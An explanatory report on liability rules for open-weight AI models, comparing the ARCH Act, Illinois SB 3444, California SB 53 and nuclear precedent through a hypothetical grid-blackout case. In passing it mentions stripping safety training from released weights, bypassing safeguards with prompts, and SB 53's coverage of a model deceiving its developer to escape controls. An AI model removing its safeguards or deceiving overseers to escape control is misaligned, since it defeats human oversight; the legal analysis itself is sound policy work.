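# Conditional liability for open-weight AI models and the commercial products built on them

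## What does releasing model weights involve, and who could be liable for the harm?

Conditional liability makes someone pay for a harm only if the harm reaches a stated catastrophic size. The leading proposal of this kind in AI policy is the ARCH Act, a July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. It would make the model's developer liable. This rule is simple to apply when one company trains a model, runs it and sells access to it. It is harder to apply to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a second laboratory may have altered the model and a third business may have sold the product that failed. The new version of European product liability law, which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, can instead make the seller of the finished product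 liable, because it exempts some free software.

### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers inside that function. A developer sets them by training the model, which means running it on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the outputs. After training, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, the code that uses them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking the developer.

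Most of the strongest models run only on servers that their developers control. Customers send requests over the internet and receive only the model's answers. The developer can log these exchanges, block requests, close accounts, or replace a faulty version with a corrected one without any action by the customer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight such models from a single month. One is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has said it will not retire before 9 November 2027. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. A developer can restrict access in this way only while it keeps the weights private.

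A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see what users do with them or withdraw access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, described these consequences in a report it wrote under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The developer can remove the file from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people who already have a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator that anyone could order to stop.

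A hospital or a bank may find an open-weight model attractive partly because it can run the model on its own machines and keep its records to itself. The developer then has no logs of how the model is used unless the user keeps some and chooses to share them. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it cannot recall or change the copies they already have.

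The loss of control is less complete for very large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, or about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even a compressed version of 1.4 terabytes is too large for a single consumer machine, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology report on the release. Whoever runs such a model probably rents capacity in a commercial data centre, so a court or regulator would have a company to contact. Small models can escape control more easily, and they make up most downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer survey.

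### Further training, lost safeguards and finished products

Other people can build on released weights as well as run them. A business can train the model further on its own data ("fine-tuning"), which typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. It can store the weights less precisely to save memory, remove some of them, or merge several models into one. It can also train a different model on the first one's outputs ("distillation"). Each of these methods produces a derivative model, which its maker can also publish.

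Developers commonly adapt models that others have released. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports more than 170,000 models built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. 华尔街见闻, citing the survey's summer edition, reported that most of the American open models released between January and July 2026 with more than 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of these adaptations only converted a file format or fitted the model to a particular chip, while others retrained the model. A buyer of an American product may therefore be relying on a Chinese laboratory's weights and on changes that someone else made to them.

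Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, so a person who can change the weights can remove the refusals. Users can also weaken the safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites research in which well-meaning users did so while adapting a model for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to flag the change. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes thousands of model versions on Hugging Face from which somebody had deliberately stripped the safeguards. Hundreds of them derived from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had held back in July 2025 for extra safety tests. OpenAI had also trained a malicious version under controlled conditions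 to see how much danger the release would add, and concluded that it would not add substantially to the danger other models already posed.

Users can also bypass a closed model's safeguards with carefully worded prompts, or by fine-tuning the model through the server, which some developers allow. NTIA nonetheless judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

The original developer therefore has to take most of its measures against misuse before release. Moonshot, for example, left cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model still solves 81% of the problems on an internal cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction, according to company figures reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

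The last step is integration, in which a business builds a model into a product or service that it supplies to others. The integrator decides what data the model receives, what its output can trigger, and whether a person checks the output first. Its customers may not know which model the product uses. Moonshot's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, and requires a product to display the model's name only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. A company that offers the model to others as a service and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement. Many licences require less. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), again drawing on Hugging Face's figures, reported that more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion weights carry fairly permissive licences that allow commercial use. Where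 a licence does forbid some use, the developer may struggle to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

People often call all open-weight models "open source", but the label is wrong for most of them. In software, the term means that others can study and rebuild a program as well as run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction may matter in court because the European exemption is for free and open-source software.

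### Open-weight models at the end of 2026

The strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 were Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, it identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days before, was the top American open model, with 323 points and a lag of 177 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Other developers that publish weights include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, Nvidia in the United States, and Mistral in Europe. Mistral released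 the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as Moonshot, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

One general measure puts the leading open model three months behind the frontier and the best American open model six months behind, and others give similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, using data on how long a task a model can complete. The gap looks somewhat wider for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, gives six to seven months as of October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in the summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching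 up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a less flattering estimate. It puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One explanation is that developers, knowingly or not, train towards the public tests. If so, a company that picks an open model on its published scores may be getting a weaker model than it thinks. Open models are probably even further behind the models that closed developers have in their own laboratories, since Raschka could date only the models that the public can use.

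Even ten months is not long. The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the gap in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In AISI's view, releasing a dangerous model creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. These abilities are already considerable. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

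### Who can owe what to whom

Developers face little regulation before releasing a model, at least in the United States. Until that changes, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the governing law will largely be tort, the general law on when one person must compensate another for an injury. American courts have begun to hear tort claims about AI, many of them over harm to a single person, such as a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They have not yet had to decide who is liable for a mass disaster involving an open-weight model, and they would have to rely on old legal concepts to do so.

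Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor all morning must pay the customer who slips on it. The injured person has to show what a careful person would have done, which is much harder for a training run than for a spill. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for claims against AI developers, while most earlier scholars preferred other rules. One of his reasons is that negligence takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders.

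Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. In many American states, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner was holding the leash, though the victim still has to prove that the dog caused the injury.

Product liability holds those who make or supply a defective product responsible for the harm the defect causes. If a new toaster catches fire because of bad wiring, the family whose kitchen burns can claim against the manufacturer, even though they bought the toaster from a shop. The family often need not prove that anyone at the factory was careless, but the claim still requires a defective product. When somebody gives away model weights, which are a file of numbers, it is debatable whether the weights are a product and whether they are defective.

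Often more than one party is liable for the same loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. If two drivers race each other and injure a cyclist, who loses $100,000, the cyclist can collect the full sum from whichever driver has insurance. The driver who paid can then sue the other for contribution, which is a share of that sum, perhaps half, but can collect only what the other driver has. The solvent defendant, rather than the victim, therefore bears the risk that another liable party is bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify. This risk matters for open-weight models because a derivative model can come from a small group with no assets.

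Ordinary law applies these rules to small and large losses alike. Liability becomes conditional when the law imposes a duty to pay only above a threshold of harm. Suppose a town makes a fireworks company pay, without proof of carelessness, for any explosion that destroys at least fifty houses. If an explosion destroys forty-nine, the owners have only the claims they would have had without the special rule. The threshold is independent of fault, so a legislature could attach one to either negligence or strict liability. Conditional immunity, by contrast, protects a developer from liability for catastrophic harm if the developer has met stated conditions.

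### Laboratory A, Laboratory B and Company C

An invented case lets us compare the rules on the same facts. Laboratory A trains a general-purpose model and publishes its weights for free. Laboratory B trains the model further and republishes it. Company C builds B's version into grid-control software, which it sells. A fault blacks out a region, killing 120 people and causing $1.4 billion in property losses, of which $1.1 billion is business property. The question is which one or more of A, B and C must pay.

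## How can liability depend on the size of the harm?

The hypothetical blackout, with 120 deaths and $1.4 billion in property losses, is a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but a statute needs a more exact test. Its drafters have to decide which kinds of harm count, how much of each is enough, whether a court may add separate incidents together, and who determines that the total has reached the threshold.

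### The parts of a trigger

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act, 2026) treats harm as catastrophic if an AI model causes 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act sets no numerical threshold for infrastructure disruption, so a short power cut that killed nobody could lead to a lawsuit over whether the disruption was "significant".

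Even the dollar figure is open to dispute, because the ARCH Act does not define damage to property. A grid failure ruins some machines, but it also closes undamaged factories, and their lost sales may be the larger sum. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, a set of American rules on nuclear accidents, is more specific. It counts the cost of putting property back into use, the loss of its use, and money lost through protective measures, which would include an evacuation.

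Under the ARCH Act, the 100 deaths can come from a single event or from everything that one developer's models do over any twelve months. A developer whose models caused nine deaths a month in unrelated incidents would pass the threshold in the twelfth month, with 108, but one whose models caused eight a month never would. The Act therefore covers deaths that accumulate gradually from a popular product as well as the sudden disasters that the word "catastrophic" suggests. For property damage, the Act uses the same twelve-month period but does not make clear whether losses from several models, or several developers, count towards one total.

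The Act names no official to declare a catastrophe, so a court would have to decide whether one had occurred, probably while hearing a claim for compensation. A family that lost one person would have to prove 99 other deaths as well.

Strict liability can also depend on the type of harm or on how advanced the system is. Arnold, in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. That rule would cover even a biological attack that killed three people. Arnold also suggested that Congress consider either strict liability for the malicious use of open-sourced weights or a duty to keep weights secure. In its recommendations to the Senate, the Future of Life Institute (2024) tied strict liability to how advanced a system was. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose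 systems would be strictly liable, and developers one tier down would have to prove that they had not been negligent. A developer can tell which tier it is in before release, but if liability depends on the harm, nobody knows which rule applies until the harm has occurred.

### The nuclear precedent

Proposals for AI liability often borrow from nuclear law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on it, along with aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare, for a scheme of safety documentation and accountability. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry can owe after an accident and makes sure that money up to the limit is available. In 1966, Congress added a special rule for the worst accidents, termed "extraordinary nuclear occurrences" (*Public Law 89-645*).

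The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, decides whether an accident qualifies by applying two tests, and the accident must pass both. It passes the first, which concerns the release of radiation, if, for example, someone outside the site received, or could have received, a whole-body dose above 20 rems. Most Americans receive less than one rem a year. The second test concerns damage. An accident passes it if five or more people outside the site died or went to hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of injury, or if one person lost at least $2.5 million or everyone together lost at least $5 million. It also passes if at least 50 people lost $5,000 or more each and the total reached $1 million.

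The dollar figures date from 1968. The $5 million threshold would be near $50 million at today's prices, so inflation has lowered it by about 90% in real terms. The ARCH Act's $1 billion is not adjusted for inflation either.

A declaration makes it easier for victims to win because it brings the operator's liability close to strict liability. *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the Price-Anderson Act, lets the NRC require reactor operators and their insurers to agree in advance to give up certain defences. After a declaration, they can no longer argue that the operator took proper care, that the victim was partly to blame, or that they are immune as a charity or public body. They also cannot argue that the victim sued too late, if the suit comes within three years of when the victim knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause.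 The victim still has to prove the injury, its cost, and that the accident caused it.

Without a declaration, victims sue under ordinary law and face whatever defences it allows, but the same insurance pays if they win. The nuclear threshold therefore changes only what a victim must prove, which is an important difference from the AI proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), dozens of smaller reactor incidents have led to payments.

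The Act also concentrates payment in a single source. Victims may have claims against a reactor's operator, its builder and the supplier of a faulty valve, but the operator's cover pays on behalf of anyone who is legally liable, which lawyers call "economic channeling". The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) defends this arrangement because it avoids disputes among contractors over who was responsible. Before 1957, each layer of contractors on a government nuclear project had to negotiate its own indemnity, and the firms at risk could number in the thousands. The Act protects the group's members, so they have an interest in defending it, but their practical point seems right. A victim of the invented blackout would have no such source of money, and Laboratory A, Laboratory B and Company C could each blame the other two.

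The cover comes in two layers. Each reactor site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country contributes up to $158 million. With 95 reactors and a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion, which is the most the industry can owe. Each reactor would pay at most $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Above the cap, Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

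Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not bear the full cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage by media estimates. The Congressional Research Service puts the American limit for a similar accident at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable fund and may be paid sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

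### Three Mile Island

The main test of the threshold was the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down and the governor advised some people within five miles to leave. More than a year later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) determined that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The reactor was badly damaged but released little radiation. The highest dose anyone actually received was probably around 75 millirem, less than a two-hundredth of the 20-rem threshold.

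In *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, Travers (2000), the NRC's senior staff official, put payments for the Three Mile Island accident at more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs. That is more than fourteen times the $5 million in the damage test. The NRC made no finding on damage because the accident had already failed the release test, and it had to pass both. The accident still accounts for more claims under the Act than any other, and the NRC appears never to have declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

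Travers explained that the test fitted badly because Congress had expected a nuclear accident to be a sudden, large release of radioactive material, not a long emergency that caused anxiety and evacuations but exposed people to little radiation. In 1985 the NRC proposed several new tests, two of which would have cut the 20-rem figure to 5. Travers recommended dropping them all because Congress had wanted the special rule only for exceptional events. One commenter had also warned that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might make cover hard to get. In *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), Public Citizen protested that the agency had taken 21 years to answer a petition from people who lived near the plant.

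An agency may also be reluctant to call something very dangerous. Until 1988, the Department of Energy routinely protected its nuclear contractors only when an official found a risk of at least $60 million in damage. According to the contractors' group, officials often had difficulty making that finding for political and public relations reasons. Congress responded by making the protection mandatory for every activity that carried a risk of public liability.

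### A threshold that grants immunity

In February 2026, Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced a bill that uses a catastrophe threshold to protect developers. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm must come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. (A weapon does not meet the definition without harm on that scale, though some press accounts list the weapons as a separate kind of harm.) Unlike the ARCH Act, the bill has no twelve-month period and no rule for adding incidents together.

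A developer would not be liable for a critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. The protocol has to summarise how the developer tests for dangers, what results would make it act, how it reduces the risks and how it protects unreleased weights. The transparency report has to include the test results. The developer may redact both documents to protect trade secrets. The bill sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, so a developer could follow a poor protocol and still qualify. A developer would not need to publish anything for a new model if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety rules under the European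 Union's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

These conditions suit a developer that publishes weights. Nearly all of them concern what the developer does before release, and the duty to describe later monitoring applies only to the extent that the developer deploys the model itself. Laboratory A could meet every condition and then publish its weights.

The blackout's deaths and losses are large enough for the bill to cover it, but a court would also have to find that a person who made the same mistake at the grid's controls would have committed a crime. If it did, Laboratory A could claim immunity. Laboratory B could claim it only if it had itself trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. A small firm that had only adapted someone else's model would not qualify. Neither would Company C, unless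 it also trained such models. The bill could therefore remove the richest developer from the case and leave the victims to seek compensation from the integrator.

Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a notable change for a company that had mostly resisted restrictive bills, and notes that critics found the measure unusually permissive. The text supports the critics on negligence, which alone would not cause a developer to lose its immunity. The bill stalled in the spring. The Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026), lists the last action as a return to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May.

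A different Illinois bill got further and is awaiting the governor's signature, according to the law firm McDermott's briefing *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo yearly outside audits. State officials would enforce it, and private parties would have no right to sue under it.

### Thresholds that define safety duties

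A legislature can also use a catastrophe threshold before any harm occurs, to specify which dangers developers must plan for. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Only public officials could have enforced these duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might prove equally dangerous.

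A year later he signed SB 53, which is narrower. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, so nine unrelated deaths a month would never qualify. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but victims cannot sue under the law. They can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and might use the developer's published plan as evidence.

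New York's RAISE Act began with thresholds like those in SB 3444. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set them at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and likewise does not itself give victims a right to sue.

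| Rule | Legal status | Size of harm | How the harm must arise | What the threshold does | Can victims sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Model bill, July 2026 | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1bn in property damage, or significant disruption of infrastructure | Any way, if an AI model causes it | Makes developers strictly liable | Yes |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Bill, back in committee since May 2026 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn | Weapon of mass destruction, or autonomous conduct that would be a crime | Protects developers that meet the conditions | No; it blocks claims |
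| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500m | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, autonomous crimes, or comparably grave threats | Defines safety duties | No |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn, in one incident | Help with weapons, autonomous crimes or cyberattacks, or escape from human control | Defines planning and reporting duties | No |
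| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn, as passed in June 2025; since amended | Weapons or autonomous crimes, as passed | Defines planning and reporting duties | No |
| Price-Anderson Act | In force; special rule since 1966 | Five deaths or hospitalisations, or $5m in total, among other tests | Substantial release of radiation beyond the site | Removes defences | Yes, by an ordinary claim |

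Federal law could displace the state measures. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his staff to draft a single national framework for Congress. The order cannot repeal state statutes, but Congress can override them. SB 3444 would cease to apply once federal rules imposed overlapping requirements on developers.

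A federal statute could also take over claims for compensation, as the Price-Anderson Act largely has. The contractors' group cites a 2021 appeals court decision holding that the Act displaces state-law claims arising from a nuclear incident. It also cites a 2015 decision by another court that let a state nuisance claim go ahead where the plaintiffs had alleged a nuclear incident but not proved one.

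### Either side of $1 billion

A threshold creates a jump in what a developer owes. Suppose a model damages property without killing anyone or disrupting infrastructure. The victims have a 30% chance of winning under ordinary law, because they would struggle to prove carelessness, but would certainly win under strict liability. Suppose also that the harm arose by one of the routes in SB 3444 and that the developer had met that bill's conditions. The developer can then expect to pay, on average:

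| Rule | Damage of $0.99bn | Damage of $1.01bn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | $297m | $303m |
| Strict liability above $1bn, as in the ARCH Act | $297m | $1,010m |
| Strict liability only for the part above $1bn | $297m | $310m |
| Immunity from $1bn, as in SB 3444 | $297m | $0 |

Under the ARCH Act, an extra $20 million of damage would add $713 million to the developer's expected bill, because the developer becomes strictly liable for the whole loss. Under SB 3444, the same increase would save the developer $297 million and leave victims worse off than a slightly smaller disaster would. Both sides in a lawsuit would also have reason to spend heavily on valuing the damage, and honest estimates made after a disaster can easily differ by more than 2%.

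If the developer were strictly liable only for the part of the harm above $1 billion, the jump would nearly disappear, as the third row of figures shows. But the victims would then have to prove fault to recover most of their losses, which is the difficulty the ARCH Act is supposed to remove.

The jump probably matters less when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, because the developer cannot know whether a failure would cost $0.99 billion or $1.01 billion and has to consider the whole range of possible losses. A developer that runs its own model may later be able to shut it down as losses approach the threshold, but this is not possible for a developer that has published the weights.

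Because the ARCH Act adds up harms over twelve months, the jump in liability also depends on when the harms occur. For example, three separate failures of one model might each destroy $400 million of property. If they happen in January, June and December of the same year, the twelve-month total is $1.2 billion, and the developer owes all of it without proof of fault. If the third failure happens the following February instead, no twelve-month period contains more than $800 million of harm. The victims are then left with ordinary claims, worth $360 million on average at the same 30% chance, so the two-month delay reduces the developer's expected liability by $840 million.

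The January victims must also decide when to sue. Their claims are ordinary ones until December, when someone else's loss turns them into strict liability claims. Under the Act, they have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury, or should have, so they could wait to see whether more failures follow. The Act has no rule for victims who settled for less before their claims changed.

### Strict liability for catastrophes only

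According to the ARCH Act's findings, its drafters singled out catastrophes because a very large disaster can exceed what any victim or business customer could absorb or insure against. They also argue that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, and that a small number of companies create it and profit from it. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) summary of the bill adds that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence about training and safety choices is inside the developer's laboratory.

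Another argument for the limit is that it leaves most everyday uses of AI under ordinary law. General strict liability would make developers pay for every kind of mistake, even in uses that do far more good than harm. Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence law takes better account of benefits to outsiders is stronger for everyday uses than for a disaster that kills hundreds.

The argument about hidden evidence does not justify the threshold so well, because a person injured by an AI model in an accident that hurts nobody else has the same trouble getting evidence from inside the laboratory, and usually much less money for lawyers and experts. The ARCH Act expressly preserves ordinary claims, so victims of smaller harms can still sue, but the developer's liability then depends on what they can prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026) gives a child's suicide as an example in the summary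 of its separate model bill for product liability, so the drafters evidently do not expect the catastrophe rule to be enough on its own.

Near misses are a harder problem. Suppose a type of model failure causes a $2 billion disaster one time in twenty, and an engineer catches it before it does any harm the other nineteen times. Each failure then has an expected cost of $100 million, but the developer pays nothing for the nineteen that were caught. Ordinary liability law has the same gap, because nobody can sue over an injury that did not occur.

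In principle the gap does not matter, because a developer that expects to pay the full $2 billion when a failure does cause harm already has reason to spend up to $100 million to prevent each failure. This reasoning fails if the developer would go bankrupt long before paying $2 billion, so some scholars want courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. A reporting duty can also cover some near misses. SB 53's duty applies to certain incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, even if nobody is hurt.

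## What would a conditional strict liability law impose on a developer that released weights?

The ARCH Act is a template for state legislation. The Future of Life Institute left the state's name blank and put the computing threshold and starting date in square brackets so that legislators could choose their own. No legislature appears to have introduced the bill by late 2026, so no committee or court has reviewed its wording, which has gaps that matter especially to developers that publish weights.

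### Which developers the Act would cover

Only a "frontier AI developer" can be liable under the Act. To qualify, a company must have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). It must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model, which is one that can work in at least two areas of thought, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm.

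The capability test would rarely help a developer in court, because a model that has caused a catastrophe was evidently capable of causing one. Laboratory A could argue that its model became dangerous only when Company C connected it to a power grid, where almost any faulty software can do great damage. If the court rejected that argument, strict liability would depend on the computing test.

The bill applies its computing test to the developer, not to the model that caused the harm. A laboratory that had trained one huge private model would still be a frontier developer when it published a much smaller one. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, instead applies the 10^26 test to the model.

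The summary's test and the bill's test could treat OpenAI's gpt-oss differently. The larger version uses about 5 billion weights at a time, far too few to reach 10^26 operations in any realistic training run. gpt-oss would therefore fall outside the law under the summary's test, but inside it under the bill's test if it could cause a catastrophe and OpenAI had trained another model above the threshold. The summary names OpenAI and Meta as examples of companies the law would cover.

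The bill also does not specify when a developer must have met the test. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model in 2027 that it trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and in 2029 trains a private model with four times as many. If the published model causes a disaster in 2030, the victims could argue that the laboratory was by then a frontier developer. The laboratory would answer that it was not one when it released the weights, and that the release was its last chance to prevent the harm.

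The definition extends to companies in the same group if one controls the other by managing its AI training or releases day to day. A parent company that ran the training could not escape liability by having a subsidiary with no assets publish the weights. Passive investors, lenders and individual board members are not liable.

### Strict liability, and a clause that may remove the condition

A frontier developer would owe compensation for all catastrophic harm its model caused, however careful the developer had been. It could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The Act has no exception for deliberate misuse, so a developer could be liable to the victims of a weapon that someone else built with the model's help.

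The Act reaches this result by declaring frontier AI development an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category in American common law that includes blasting with explosives. Courts normally decide whether an activity belongs in this category by weighing factors such as how serious the risk is and whether reasonable care can remove it, but the Act would make that decision in advance.

The declaration has no catastrophe threshold. It covers the development, training and release of any frontier model by a frontier developer, and another clause preserves all common-law claims. Someone who was the only person hurt in an accident could use the two clauses together to argue that the state has declared the activity abnormally dangerous, and that the common law already makes people strictly liable for harm from such activities. If a court agreed, strict liability would no longer depend on the size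 of the harm.

The summary describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm", but the bill has no such wording. A court would probably still apply that limit, because the bill's stated purpose mentions only catastrophic harms. A legislature could remove the doubt by copying the summary's wording into the bill.

A modest harm could also qualify as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which has no numerical threshold. The Act uses a federal statute's definition of "critical infrastructure", which covers systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety, and adds assets that are equally vital to a single state. Both definitions depend on how important the system is, so even a short power cut could qualify if the grid is vital enough.

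### The chain of development

The Act makes all frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes whoever built the base model, whoever materially fine-tuned or enhanced it, and whoever released weights that made the harmful deployment possible. A developer avoids this liability only if its contribution was so remote that no reasonable factfinder could call it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability.

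Distillation can put a company in the chain without its consent. Suppose a laboratory collects millions of answers from a closed model, against the owner's terms of service, and trains an open-weight model on them. The chain expressly includes the developer of a base model that someone distilled into another model. The closed model's owner could therefore be liable for a release it tried to forbid, unless it persuaded the court that its contribution was too remote. A court might later assign it a small share, but the victims could still collect the whole sum from it.

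Nobody outside the chain is liable under the Act. It lists the exempt groups, including businesses that use, host, integrate or resell a model, cloud providers, suppliers of data and software tools, end users, and accredited universities. The exemption applies only to those independent of every frontier developer in the chain, meaning they are neither such a developer nor a company whose AI development is under the same day-to-day management. A university that trained a frontier model would fail this condition, even though universities are on the list. Company C would lose the exemption if Laboratory A's managers also ran C's AI development, but not merely because A owned some of C's shares.

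The Act's findings justify the exemption on the ground that developers use contracts to pass liability to businesses with limited ability to test or safeguard the models. That describes the customer of a closed model, who sees only the model's answers. But a business with its own copy of the weights, like Company C, can test the model for months, retrain it, refuse to install a new version, and require an engineer to approve every command to the grid. Laboratory A cannot see that a grid is using its model. Publishing the weights moves much of the control from A to C, but the Act assigns liability as though that control had stayed with A.

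The exemption still has a reasonable defence. Having a copy of the weights does not mean a small software company can find a rare fault among billions of numbers, and such a company could not pay for the damage from a regional blackout. C would also remain open to negligence and product liability claims. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain.

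### Lawsuits, penalties and indemnities

Victims could sue individually or as a class. A contract could not force them into arbitration or limit what they could recover under the Act. Open-weight licences commonly disclaim all liability for what the model does, but those disclaimers would not block these claims.

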